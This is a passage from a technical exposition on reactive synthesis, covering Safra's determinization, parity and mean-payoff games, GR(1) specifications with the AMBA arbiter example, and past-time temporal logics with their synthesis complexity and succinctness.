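| Deterministic automaton | 2^(O(n log n)) states, which is 2^(2^(O(m))) |
| Game | at most 2^m + 1 positions per state of the deterministic automaton |

The last row follows from Finkbeiner's description of the game. The game has one position for each automaton state, where the system moves, and one for each pair of a state and a possible output, where the environment moves. A formula of length m mentions at most m output facts, so there are at most 2^m outputs.

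As with LTLf, the second exponential comes from determinization, but the subset construction no longer works on infinite traces. For example, the two-state automaton for F G b ("eventually be in B and stay there") may move from its waiting state to its final state whenever the robot is in B. If the robot alternates between B and the corridor forever, the set of possible states includes the final state infinitely often, even though every run that moves to the final state fails one step later. The sets can't be used to tell whether one run stays in the final state or new runs keep reaching it and failing.

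No deterministic Büchi automaton can express this goal. Suppose one did. If we keep the robot in B, the automaton must eventually visit an accepting state, because staying in B forever would satisfy the goal. We can then send the robot out for one step, bring it back, and wait for the next accepting state. Repeating this forever produces a trace that the automaton accepts, even though the robot violates the goal by leaving B infinitely often.

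A deterministic automaton therefore needs a richer acceptance condition. Robert McNaughton showed in 1966 that every Büchi automaton has an equivalent deterministic automaton of this kind, but his construction was doubly exponential, which would make LTL synthesis triply exponential. Shmuel Safra found a singly exponential construction in 1988.

Each state of Safra's automaton is a tree whose nodes contain sets of states of the original automaton:

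- The root contains every state that some run could have reached, as in the subset construction.
- When some of the runs in a node visit an accepting state, a new child node starts to follow those runs.
- When the children of a node together contain all of its states, every state in the node is reachable by a run that has recently visited an accepting state. The node then gives a signal, and its children disappear.

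The new automaton accepts a trace if some node eventually stays in the tree forever and signals infinitely often. For F G b, the root always contains the waiting state. When the robot enters B, a child containing the final state appears. If the robot stays in B, the child survives and signals at every step, so the automaton accepts. If the robot keeps leaving B, the child disappears each time, so it never stays forever.

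A tree has at most n nodes, and there are 2^(O(n log n)) possible trees, compared with 2^n possible sets. Finkbeiner notes that Max Michel proved this growth optimal. Vardi cites an experiment in which a nondeterministic automaton with 9 states became a deterministic one with 1,059,057 states, whereas the subset construction would have produced at most 512.

### Parity games

Safra's automata used an acceptance condition named after Michael Rabin, but Nir Piterman later adapted the construction to produce parity automata, which have a simpler condition. Every state has a number, called its priority, and the automaton accepts a trace if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. An automaton for F G b needs only two states, one with priority 1 for when the robot is outside B and one with priority 2 for when it is in B. It accepts if the robot eventually stays in B, because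 then only priority 2 occurs infinitely often, and rejects otherwise, because priority 1 does too.

Three priorities can express "if calls keep coming, keep answering", or G F r → G F s. A step with an answer has priority 2, a step with a call but no answer has priority 3, and any other step has priority 4. The robot loses only if calls come infinitely often but it answers only finitely many times.

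A game with this winning condition is a parity game. Backward marking still works, but the planner has to repeat it. To find where the robot can force infinitely many visits to B, for instance, the planner starts with the set of all positions and proceeds as follows:

1. Select the positions in B from which the robot can make sure that the next position is still in the set.
2. Mark backwards to find all positions from which the robot can force its way to one of those.
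3. Make the marked positions the new set, and return to step 1 until the set stops shrinking.

More priorities require more nested loops, so the simplest algorithms take about N^d time for N positions and d priorities. For a fixed goal, d is also fixed, so the time is polynomial in the size of the game. LTL synthesis in a separate domain therefore takes time exponential in the size of the domain, as LTLf synthesis does.

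When d can grow, a fast algorithm is much harder to find. Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 that deciding the winner of a parity game is in UP ∩ co-UP. This class lies inside NP ∩ co-NP, where both yes and no answers have short proofs, so parity games are unlikely to be NP-complete. In 2017 Cristian Calude and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, meaning the exponent of N grows no faster than a power of log N.

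A November 2026 result on mean-payoff games puts parity games in P. In a mean-payoff game, each move has a weight and the players compete over the long-run average. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) states that parity games reduce to the deterministic version of these games. The standard reduction gives each move from a position with priority p a weight of absolute value N^(d − p), positive if p is even and negative if p is odd. Both players have optimal memoryless strategies, so play ends in a repeating cycle. The weight for the smallest priority on the cycle is at least N times as large in absolute value as the weight for any larger priority, and a cycle has at most N positions. The average is therefore positive exactly when the smallest priority is even.

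In October 2026, *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) still described a polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games as a major open problem. OpenAI had just announced a quasi-polynomial one. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) then showed how to solve games with k random positions in N^(O(2^k)) operations. This bound is polynomial for ordinary mean-payoff games, where k = 0. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, so they can also be solved in polynomial time.

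LTL synthesis still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case with the new algorithm, because the game can have doubly exponentially many positions. If the nondeterministic automaton has n states, the game has 2^(O(n log n)) positions and O(n) priorities. The N^d algorithm therefore takes time 2^(O(n² log n)), while a polynomial algorithm takes 2^(O(n log n)). This is a substantial improvement, but n can be exponential in the formula's length m, so both bounds are doubly exponential in m.

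### A short formula for an exponentially long tape

LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-hard, so avoiding the game altogether would not help in the worst case either. Pnueli and Rosner's 1989 algorithm gives the upper bound. The matching lower bound comes from Rosner's doctoral thesis at the Weizmann Institute, which Vardi dates to 1990 and the bibliography of *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* dates to 1992. Many accounts credit both bounds to the 1989 paper.

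The hardness proof can simulate an alternating machine with 2^n tape cells, just as for finite traces. The simulation works because a very short formula can constrain the contents of a very long tape.

Suppose the system writes each cell as n address bits, lowest first, followed by one symbol for the cell's content. Adding 1 to a binary number flips a bit exactly when all the lower bits are 1. Let p mean that the current bit is 1, and let c mean that all lower bits of the current address are 1. The corresponding bit of the next address comes n + 1 steps later, so at every address bit the formula requires

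X^(n+1) p ↔ (p ↔ ¬c)

except in the last cell of a configuration, which has no next cell. A second short rule keeps c correct. For n = 20, the formula above contains 21 X operators and enforces the right order on 1,048,576 cells.

To find the cell that the environment has picked for checking, the formula compares addresses bit by bit. This takes only n comparisons, and the size of the whole formula is polynomial in n.

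A machine that accepts does so after finitely many steps, so this proof doesn't depend on the trace being infinite. The problem is hard even with the goal "eventually accept", because the system must respond correctly to every choice the environment makes.

### Designing by hand

Piterman writes that the 2EXPTIME result established synthesis as "highly intractable". Vardi replies that some specifications require a system with doubly exponentially many states. An engineer designing by hand would also have to build a system that large, so in the worst case hand design does no better than synthesis.

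Vardi derives the size of these systems from the 2EXPTIME lower bound, but a problem can be hard to decide even if its solutions are small. De Giacomo and Rubin's block game is more direct evidence, because every correct strategy for it must be that large and its goal can also be expressed in LTL.

How well the reply works depends on how one measures the system's size. Vardi notes that doubly exponentially many states correspond to exponentially many state variables, which is the number of bits a circuit has to store. A short program with that much memory can win the block game. The reply therefore applies to engineers who design state tables by hand, but not to those who find a compact program. Engineers can also change a specification when they notice that it requires far more memory than its purpose does.

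Tabajara and Vardi (2021), in *Linear Temporal Logic*, argue that the doubly exponential bound mainly reflects how succinct LTL is, and that the worst case rarely occurs in practice. They attribute the poor performance of synthesis programs to the algorithms for automata on infinite traces. Safra's trees are hard to implement efficiently, and minimizing a deterministic automaton on infinite traces is NP-complete, whereas on finite traces it takes about k log k time for k states. One remedy is to restrict the goal language, as GR(1) does.

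Filiot and colleagues keep all of LTL but avoid Safra's construction. They build a nondeterministic automaton for the negation of the goal, so a trace satisfies the goal if every run of the automaton on that trace visits accepting states only finitely often. If a strategy with finite memory wins, there is a fixed limit K on the number of these visits. For a given K, a deterministic automaton needs only one counter for each state of the original automaton, recording the most visits made by any run currently in that state. The system must keep every counter at or below K, and backward marking can solve this game without priorities.

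In theory, K may have to be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The program therefore tries K = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stops at the first value for which the system wins. One of the two players always has a winning strategy, so the program also tests whether the environment can force the negation of the goal. In all the experiments, a value of K below 3 was enough to determine the winner.

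## GR(1), a restricted goal language with efficient synthesis

GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes singly exponential time. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced it in 2006. GR(1) can't express some goals that LTL can, and users have to spell out details that a synthesis program for full LTL would work out from a short formula.

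### The form of a specification

A GR(1) specification divides the variables into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the system sets. Each side then has three parts:

| Part | Environment | System |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | possible inputs at the start | permissible outputs at the start |
| Step-by-step rules | possible next inputs, given the current state | permissible next outputs, given the current state and the next inputs |
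| Recurring conditions | assumptions a₁, …, aₘ | guarantees g₁, …, gₙ |

The recurring conditions form the goal

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

A GR(1) formula requires that if the environment makes every assumption true infinitely often, the system makes every guarantee true infinitely often. Each assumption or guarantee describes a single state and contains no temporal operators. For example, a formula with one assumption and one guarantee can express "if calls keep coming, keep answering".

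A specification like this already defines a game. Its states are the combinations of variable values, and the rules determine the legal moves. At each step the environment picks inputs, then the system sees them and picks outputs. A player with no legal move loses. The program doesn't have to translate a formula into an automaton and determinize it.

### Three nested loops

The algorithm extends the repeated backward marking for goals such as "visit B infinitely often". Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the system can make sure that the next state is in S. The system wins from exactly the states in

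νZ ⋀ⱼ μY ⋁ᵢ νX [ (gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X)) ]

The symbols ν and μ are loops that run until they reach a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. A ν loop starts with all states and removes some in each round, while a μ loop starts with none and adds some. The symbol ⋀ⱼ keeps the states that pass for every guarantee, and ⋁ᵢ keeps those that pass for at least one assumption.

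While the system pursues the guarantee gⱼ, a state can qualify in three ways:

- gⱼ holds now, and the system can stay in Z, where it can pursue the next guarantee.
- The system can move into Y, which brings it closer to gⱼ.
- aᵢ is false now, and the system can stay in X.

The X loop covers the case where the environment stalls. From a state in X, either the system eventually makes progress towards gⱼ, or aᵢ stays false forever and the system wins because the assumption fails. The Y loop adds states progressively further from gⱼ. The Z loop removes states from which the system could reach one guarantee but not then continue to the others.

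The resulting strategy pursues g₁, then g₂ and so on, and returns to g₁ after gₙ. Besides the current state, it only has to store which guarantee comes next.

### Quadratic or cubic in an exponential number

For a game with N states, each of the three loops can run up to N times, which gives a cubic bound. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* reduces this to about m · n · N² computations of Pre by reusing earlier results as starting points for the loops. A program that handles states one at a time needs about m · n · N · T steps, where T is the number of transitions. T can be as large as N², so this is also cubic in N at worst.

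The time is polynomial in N, but N is exponential in the number of variables. With twenty variables, N² is already about 1.1 trillion.

No algorithm can avoid this exponential running time in the worst case, because GR(1) can express the problem of reaching a state against an opponent, which is EXPTIME-complete. To express this problem, the user adds a variable that turns on when the system reaches the state and then stays on, and makes "this variable is on" the only guarantee.

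In practice, programs store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that represent true-or-false functions and store repeated parts only once. One computation of Pre handles a whole set at once, and the running time depends more on the size of the diagrams than on N.

### An arbiter for two clients

Piterman works through an arbiter that gives two clients access to a bus. Client i controls its request rᵢ, and the arbiter controls the grant gᵢ. The rules take each client through four stages:

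| Stage | Request | Grant | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | off | the client, by requesting |
| Waiting | on | off | the arbiter, by granting |
| Using the bus | on | on | the client, by dropping its request |
| Finished | off | on | the arbiter, by withdrawing the grant |

For example, the rule (rᵢ ∧ ¬gᵢ) → X rᵢ requires a waiting client to keep its request on. Another rule forbids granting both clients the bus at once, which leaves 12 of the 16 combinations of the two clients' stages. Both clients start idle. The guarantee G F (rᵢ ↔ gᵢ) requires each client to be idle or using the bus infinitely often.

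The arbiter can't satisfy this specification, because once client 1 has the bus, it can keep it forever while client 2 waits. Piterman therefore adds the assumptions that neither client uses the bus forever, written G F ¬(rᵢ ∧ gᵢ) for each client i.

The algorithm now finds a strategy. Take the guarantee for client 2:

1. The first round of the Y loop adds the six states in which client 2 is idle or using the bus.
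2. In five of the other six states, the arbiter can bring client 2 to one of these stages in a single step, so the second round adds them.
3. The remaining state has client 1 using the bus and client 2 waiting. The arbiter can only wait. If client 1 stops, the next state is one of those already added. If it never stops, it violates its assumption. The X loop therefore keeps this state, and the second round adds it too.

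All 12 states qualify, and by symmetry they also qualify for client 1. The Z loop removes none of them, so the arbiter wins from the start. Without the assumptions, step 3 would fail, and the Z loop would eventually remove every state.

### The AMBA bus

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* also reports on an industrial arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB bus, which connects processors, memory and other devices on a chip. Up to 16 of these devices, called masters, can request the bus. The specification has four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees, including one that no master waits forever.

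Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Deciding whether a strategy existed took a small part of this time. The program spent most of it constructing the strategy, mainly reordering the variables in the decision diagrams to keep them small.

The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times as large as a handwritten one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. But the specification was short and easy to change, and ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in an early version.

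These figures depend heavily on how the specification is written. Adding a variable for "the current master is still requesting the bus" considerably increased the number of masters the program could handle. *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) gives a more compact specification that is also faster to synthesize from. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) applies a newer program, Slugs, to the same bus and reports efficient synthesis, provided the program reorders the diagrams while constructing the strategy.

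Sometimes a user can replace a specification with an easier one that has the same implementations. *Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues) gives the example "if calls keep coming, never answer twice without a call in between". If a system answered twice in this way, calls could still keep coming afterwards, which would violate the specification. A correct system must therefore always follow the rule, so the user can drop the "if" clause. Making such a replacement for an industrial bus arbiter let synthesis produce much smaller systems in far less time.

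### Goals that need extra variables, and goals that do not fit

"Every call eventually gets an answer", G (r → F s), is not in GR(1) form, but a user can add a variable that is on while a call is unanswered. The rules update this variable at each step, and the guarantee requires it to be off infinitely often. More generally, any goal with a deterministic Büchi automaton can serve as an assumption or a guarantee if extra variables store the automaton's state. The errand "visit A before B, and never enter C" needs two such variables.

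Each extra variable doubles N and so quadruples the quadratic bound, which means ten extra variables multiply the bound by about a million. Some goals need far more, such as the goal about matching n-bit room codes, which needs 2^n extra variables, one for each possible code. The GR(1) version of this goal is therefore exponentially longer than its LTL formula, and synthesis can again take doubly exponential time in the length of the LTL formula.

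Other goals don't fit even with extra variables. GR(1) allows only one implication between recurring conditions, so it can't express two independent ones:

(G F r₁ → G F s₁) ∧ (G F r₂ → G F s₂)

Merging G F r₁ → G F s₁ and G F r₂ → G F s₂ into (G F r₁ ∧ G F r₂) → (G F s₁ ∧ G F s₂) gives a weaker goal, because the robot would no longer have to serve client 1 if client 2 stopped calling. The goal "eventually be in B and stay there" can't be one of several guarantees, because no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes it. It can be written on its own as G F ¬b → G F false, but this takes up the formula's only implication.

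The GR(1) game also differs slightly from the formula "if the environment meets its specification, the system meets its own". Suppose the environment must keep x on and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x and turn y off infinitely often. Under the plain formula, the system can win by always keeping y off. This breaks its own rule, but it also stops the environment from meeting its specification, because x and y can't be equal while x stays on. The GR(1) game forbids this move, so the system loses. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* argues that this result is preferable because it exposes a badly designed specification. A user who wants the plain formula can add two variables that record whether each side has broken its rules.

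*Finite-Trace and Generalized-Reactivity Specifications in Temporal Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2021) combines a GR(1) assumption about the environment with an LTLf goal that the agent must achieve in finitely many steps. The problem is solved as a GR(1) game with the roles reversed, in which the environment tries to satisfy its assumption forever while keeping the agent from its goal. The agent succeeds if it can prevent this. The game is easy to solve, but the automaton for the LTLf goal can still be doubly exponential.

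### Safety goals, obligations and other fragments

A safety goal, such as "never enter C", is one whose violations always occur within finitely many steps. Given a deterministic automaton for the goal, a single ν loop solves the game by removing the states from which the environment can force a violation. The automaton's size can still be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

In 2004 Rajeev Alur and Salvatore La Torre studied how the difficulty of deciding a game depends on which operators its goal formula may use. If the formula may use only "eventually" and "and", as in F (a ∧ F b) ∧ F c, a deterministic automaton needs to record only which parts the trace has already satisfied, and those parts stay satisfied. The automaton therefore has at most exponentially many states. Deciding who wins such a game on an explicitly listed graph is PSPACE-complete. Adding "next" makes the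 problem EXPTIME-complete. If formulas may also use "or", they can express the room-code goal, and the deterministic automaton can again have doubly exponentially many states.

An obligation combines safety goals and goals that a trace can satisfy in finitely many steps, using "and", "or" and "not". "Reach B and never enter C" is an obligation, but "answer every call" is not. Every obligation has a deterministic automaton that is weak, meaning that the states on any loop are either all accepting or all rejecting. The resulting game can therefore be solved in time linear in its size, without Safra's trees or parity games.

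*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) translates obligations directly into weak automata, stored as decision diagrams. Their program solves the game while it builds the automaton. On 108 specifications from SYNTCOMP, the competition for synthesis programs, it was substantially faster than its previous version.

The second exponential still remains. Duret-Lutz and colleagues include a family of obligations of length proportional to n whose deterministic automata need at least about 2^(2^n) states. In a related family with slightly longer formulas, the smallest automaton for n = 3 has 6,207 states. The older translation was faster than the new one on both families.

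### Does GR(1) cover most specifications?

Greimel and colleagues write that GR(1) formulas "suffice to conveniently describe most properties that occur in practice", but give no count. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) designs* makes a narrower claim, about many hardware designs from the European research project Prosyd. It calls specifications without suitable automata "not very common", also without a count, and offers two industrial examples as support.

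More systematic evidence comes from a list of 55 common specification patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert showed in 2015 that almost all of them can be translated into GR(1). Duret-Lutz and colleagues count 40 obligations among the 55. Each obligation can be a GR(1) guarantee because it can be recognized by a deterministic weak automaton, which is a special kind of deterministic Büchi automaton.

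There is less evidence about whole specifications. Duret-Lutz and colleagues found that of 959 specifications from SYNTCOMP, at least 262 are obligations and 401 are not. Their program could not classify the other 296, often because it ran out of time. Some of the 401 may fit GR(1), which allows recurring conditions that obligations exclude, so 262 is a lower bound on the number that fit. The SYNTCOMP collection is also not a random sample of what engineers write.

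A specification fits GR(1) only if all of its properties do, so the share of specifications that fit can be much lower than the share of properties that fit. If 95% of properties fitted, independently of one another, only about 36% of specifications with twenty properties would fit.

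## Goals written in the past tense

GR(1) makes synthesis faster by excluding some goals. Pure-past LTL (PPLTL) describes exactly the same sets of finite traces as LTLf, yet planning for a PPLTL goal against an unpredictable environment takes singly exponential time in the length of the goal, compared with doubly exponential time for LTLf. Expressive power can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both languages, but they do differ in how briefly they can state particular goals.

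### Looking back from the last step

PPLTL replaces the temporal operators of LTLf with operators about the past:

| Formula | Read as | Holds at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | yesterday φ | there is a previous step, and φ held there |
| φ S ψ | φ since ψ | ψ holds now or held at some earlier step, and φ has held at every step after that, up to now |
| O φ | once φ | φ holds now or held at some earlier step |
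| H φ | historically φ | φ holds now and held at every earlier step |

A finite trace satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula holds at its last step. "Visit A before B, and never enter C" becomes

O b ∧ H (b → O a) ∧ H ¬c

that is, the robot has been in B, it had already been in A whenever it was in B, and it has never been in C. "Answer every call" becomes ¬(¬s S (r ∧ ¬s)), meaning that no call has gone without an answer since it came in.

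Neither formula is much longer than its LTLf version, and for some rules the past version is easier to write. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the example "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand", which needs a noticeably longer formula in LTLf.

### One bit per subformula

φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held one step ago. Y φ holds now if φ held one step ago. A program can therefore evaluate a past formula as the run unfolds, storing one bit for each temporal subformula and never going back over the trace.

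The robot's errand needs four bits. Since H φ is short for ¬O ¬φ, the program can store "has been in C" instead of "has never been in C", and "has been in B too early", O (b ∧ ¬O a), instead of H (b → O a). All four bits start as "no". On the trace corridor, A, corridor, B they change as follows:

| Step | Location | O a | O b | O (b ∧ ¬O a) | O c | Goal holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | corridor | no | no | no | no | no |
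| 2 | A | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | corridor | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | B | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Each row depends only on the row above it and the current location. At step 4, for example, O b becomes true because the robot is in B. The "too early" bit stays false because O a is true. If the robot had gone straight to B, that bit would have become true and stayed true, so the run could never have satisfied the goal.

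These bits are the state of a deterministic automaton. With k bits, the automaton has at most 2^k states, so a past formula of length m has a deterministic automaton with 2^(O(m)) states. Four bits allow 16 combinations, but only three can occur while the robot follows the rules. These match the three states of the automaton for the LTLf version of this errand.

The same calculation works for LTLf if it runs backwards. Whether φ U ψ holds at a step depends on that step and on what holds one step later, so a program with a complete recording of the run could start at the last step and work back, storing one bit per subformula. A robot choosing its next action has no record of later steps, so the automaton uses nondeterminism to cover what might hold later, and determinizing it adds the second exponential.

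De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues derive the bound for past formulas from this symmetry. They replace each past operator with its future counterpart and build an alternating automaton from the resulting formula. They then apply a theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, which states that for every alternating automaton with k states there is a deterministic automaton with 2^k states that accepts the same traces in reverse.

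### Compiling past goals for ordinary planners

In 2022 De Giacomo and colleagues turned the one-bit update into a translation for existing planners:

1. Add one new fact to the domain for each subformula of the form Y φ or φ S ψ. It records what held one step ago.
2. Add rules that compute the current value of every subformula from the current state and the new facts.
3. Give every action the same extra effects, which copy the current values into the new facts.
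4. Make "the whole formula holds now" the new goal.

The result is an ordinary reachability task, with only twenty new facts for the goal of visiting twenty rooms, O r₁ ∧ … ∧ O r₂₀. The translation adds no actions, so any plan for the new task is also a plan for the old one. The translation also works for unpredictable domains, because the new facts never involve a choice that the planner or the environment could exploit. In these domains, the planner returns a memoryless strategy for the new task, and the robot uses the new facts as its memory when it acts in the real building.

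Planning for PPLTL goals is PSPACE-complete in a predictable world, the same as for LTLf. In an unpredictable world, it is EXPTIME-complete in both the size of the domain and the size of the goal. De Giacomo and colleagues describe this as no harder than planning to reach a state, which is true when the domain and goal grow together. If the domain is fixed, PPLTL goals are still harder, because the difficulty of planning for a reachability goal grows only polynomially with the size of the goal.

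Their program, Plan4Past, produces tasks for two existing planners, Fast Downward for predictable domains and MyND for unpredictable ones. To measure the overhead, they rewrote the goals of 322 competition problems in the form "once, the goal held" and compared the running times with those of the originals. The running times were close, even on the harder problems.

The experiments also compared Plan4Past with two programs that build the goal's automaton explicitly. The tasks included stacking up to 20 blocks in a given order and taking up to 20 lift passengers to their floors. In the predictable domains, the planner solved far larger goals within the five-minute limit when it used Plan4Past's translation. In an unpredictable version of the blocks world, Plan4Past did much better than one of the other programs and about as well as the second. All three programs failed on most instances of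 a domain about driving with unreliable tyres.

The comparison used goals that are short in both languages, because no benchmarks with general past goals existed and translating existing LTLf benchmarks would have taken too much computation. The experiments therefore show that the compilation is efficient, but not how often users' goals have short past versions. Lists of common patterns provide some evidence on that. De Giacomo and colleagues give past versions of seven operators from PDDL and fourteen templates from business process modelling, and nearly all are about as short as the LTLf versions.

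### Past formulas for endless goals

PPLTL describes finite traces, so it can't directly express goals such as answering calls forever. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) extends it to infinite traces by stating which prefixes must satisfy a past formula. A prefix is the part of the trace up to some step.

| Formula | Prefixes that must satisfy φ | Example |
|---|---|---|
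| ∀ φ | all | ∀ ¬c: never enter C |
| ∃ φ | at least one | ∃ (b ∧ O a): get to B after visiting A |
| ∀∃ φ | infinitely many | ∀∃ ¬(¬s S (r ∧ ¬s)): answer every call |
| ∃∀ φ | all but finitely many | ∃∀ b: eventually stay in B |

PPLTL+ consists of these formulas and their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". LTLf+ is the same except that φ is an LTLf formula. Both can express exactly the goals that LTL can. This follows from a 1980s proof by Orna Lichtenstein, Amir Pnueli and Lenore Zuck that every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of "infinitely often" and "eventually always" conditions on past formulas.

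Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete for PPLTL+ and 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf+. The algorithm builds a deterministic finite-trace automaton for each φ, runs them in parallel, and turns the quantifiers into a winning condition. Even "eventually be in B and stay there", which no deterministic Büchi automaton recognizes, needs only a two-state automaton. This automaton accepts whenever the robot is currently in B, and the winning condition requires that it reject only finitely often. The algorithm never determinizes an automaton on infinite traces, so it doesn't need Safra's trees.

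The resulting game is an Emerson–Lei game, whose winning condition can be any combination of statements about which automata accept infinitely often. With N positions and k automata, solving it takes about k! · N^(k+2) steps. For a PPLTL+ formula of length m, N is at most 2^(O(m)) and k is at most m, so the total is 2^(O(m²)), which is still singly exponential. For LTLf+, N itself can be doubly exponential.

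Adding past operators to LTL while keeping the future ones leaves synthesis 2EXPTIME-hard, because the combined language contains LTL. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) notes that this language is nevertheless no more expressive than LTL. PPLTL+ has lower synthesis complexity because it allows statements about the future only in the outermost layer of a formula.

Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, built the first programs for both languages. Their first program solves the Emerson–Lei game directly to avoid converting it into a parity game. The conversion has to record the order in which the automata last accepted, which for ten automata can multiply the number of positions by about 36 million. It also destroys the compact representation of the game.

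Their second program uses the fact that some conditions become permanently settled during a play. For instance, once a prefix has satisfied φ, ∃ φ stays true whatever happens later, and the rest of the play is a simpler game without that condition. The program solves these simpler games and combines the results. It is provably more efficient in the worst case and was often much faster in their tests, but not always, so they suggest combining the two programs.

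### How the same goals can have different costs

PPLTL and LTLf express the same goals but differ in complexity because LTLf goals cannot be translated into PPLTL in polynomial time. Such a translation would allow a 2EXPTIME-complete problem to be solved in singly exponential time, which is impossible because EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME provably differ.

Comparing automaton sizes shows that some goals with short LTLf formulas have no short past formula. The argument above left open the possibility that one always exists but takes too long to find. The earlier goal about matching n-bit room codes has a short LTLf formula, but its deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states. A past formula with k temporal subformulas yields a deterministic automaton with about 2^k states, so k must be at least about 2^n. For 20-bit codes, any past version of the goal has at least about a million different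 subformulas.

Past formulas take little computation for their length because short ones can only describe goals with fairly small automata. A goal that needs an enormous automaton can still be written in PPLTL, but the formula is very long, so an algorithm that is exponential in its length still takes doubly exponential time.

### Goals that are short in only one language

In *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) prove exponential gaps in both directions. Their examples can be restated for a building with n doors, each open or shut. A setting is a combination of door positions, so there are 2^n settings. Let pᵢ mean that door i is open, let "first" stand for ¬Y true, which holds only at the first step, and let "last" stand for ¬X true, which holds only at the last.

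The goal "the doors return to their starting setting" has a short past formula:

O (¬first ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O (first ∧ pᵢ)))

Its mirror image, "the final setting has occurred before", has a short LTLf formula:

F (¬last ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ F (last ∧ pᵢ)))

Both formulas grow linearly with n. A deterministic automaton for the first goal only has to store the starting setting, but one for the second has to store every setting seen so far, since any of them could turn out to be the final one. A past formula for the second goal must be exponentially long, by the same argument as for the room codes.

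The first goal has no short LTLf formula either, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose a formula ψ of length m expressed it. Then F ψ would allow the "start" to be any step, so it would hold exactly when some setting occurs twice, and ¬F ψ would hold exactly when no setting does. Every LTLf formula has a nondeterministic automaton of singly exponential size, so ¬F ψ would have one with 2^(O(m)) states. But even a nondeterministic automaton needs about 2^(2^n) states to check that no setting occurs twice, because it must keep track of which settings have already occurred. Therefore m must be at least proportional to 2^n.

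(The proof that Artale and colleagues published skips the negation. It relies on a lemma that "some setting occurs twice" already requires a doubly exponential nondeterministic automaton. That lemma is false, because an automaton can guess which setting will recur and store only that one. Negating a formula barely changes its length, so their theorem still holds.)

The best known translations in either direction can make a formula triply exponentially longer, but nobody has shown that this growth is unavoidable. To get from LTLf to PPLTL, for instance, the method builds a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and then turns it into a past formula, which can be exponentially larger again. Part of that last increase may come only from writing out repeated subformulas. According to *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026), a past formula built from a chain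 of simple automata can be exponentially long even when it has far fewer distinct subformulas. The compilation for planners needs only one bit per distinct subformula, so having fewer of them would keep it smaller. The lower bounds for the room codes and the final door setting apply to the number of distinct subformulas, so sharing repeated parts doesn't get around them.

Artale and colleagues recommend choosing the language to suit the goal. For "the doors return to their starting setting", the past formula leads to an exponential-time algorithm. Expressing the same goal in LTLf requires an exponentially long formula, and applying a doubly exponential algorithm to it gives a triply exponential bound in n. For "the final setting has occurred before", the bound is doubly exponential in both languages, because the past formula is longer and this offsets the advantage of its faster algorithm.

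### First-order logic

First-order logic on traces is the part of S1S, the logic first used for Church's problem, whose formulas refer to steps but not to sets of steps. Its formulas can name two steps at once and compare them. "No setting occurs twice" becomes

∀x ∀y (x < y → ¬⋀ᵢ (pᵢ(x) ↔ pᵢ(y)))

where pᵢ(x) means that door i is open at step x. This formula grows in proportion to n, while both LTLf and PPLTL need exponentially long formulas for the same goal. First-order logic can also state the two earlier door goals briefly:

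| Goal | Smallest deterministic automaton | PPLTL | LTLf | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors return to their starting setting | about 2^n states | short | exponential | short |
| The final setting has occurred before | about 2^(2^n) states | exponential | short | short |
| No setting occurs twice | about 2^(2^n) states | exponential | exponential | short |

The automaton is the same whichever language the user writes in, but the length of the formula changes. Complexity classes measure difficulty relative to that length.

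On finite traces, first-order logic has the same expressive power as LTLf and PPLTL, and both translate into it in linear time. The reverse translation can lengthen a formula by more than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The door goals show only a small part of this growth, because they lack the many alternations between "for all" and "there is" that make S1S so computationally demanding.

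On infinite traces, first-order logic matches LTL. Four languages with exactly the same expressive power therefore have very different costs:

| Goal language | Deciding whether any trace satisfies the goal | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| PPLTL+ | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTLf+ | EXPSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| First-order logic | beyond any fixed tower of exponentials | beyond any fixed tower of exponentials |

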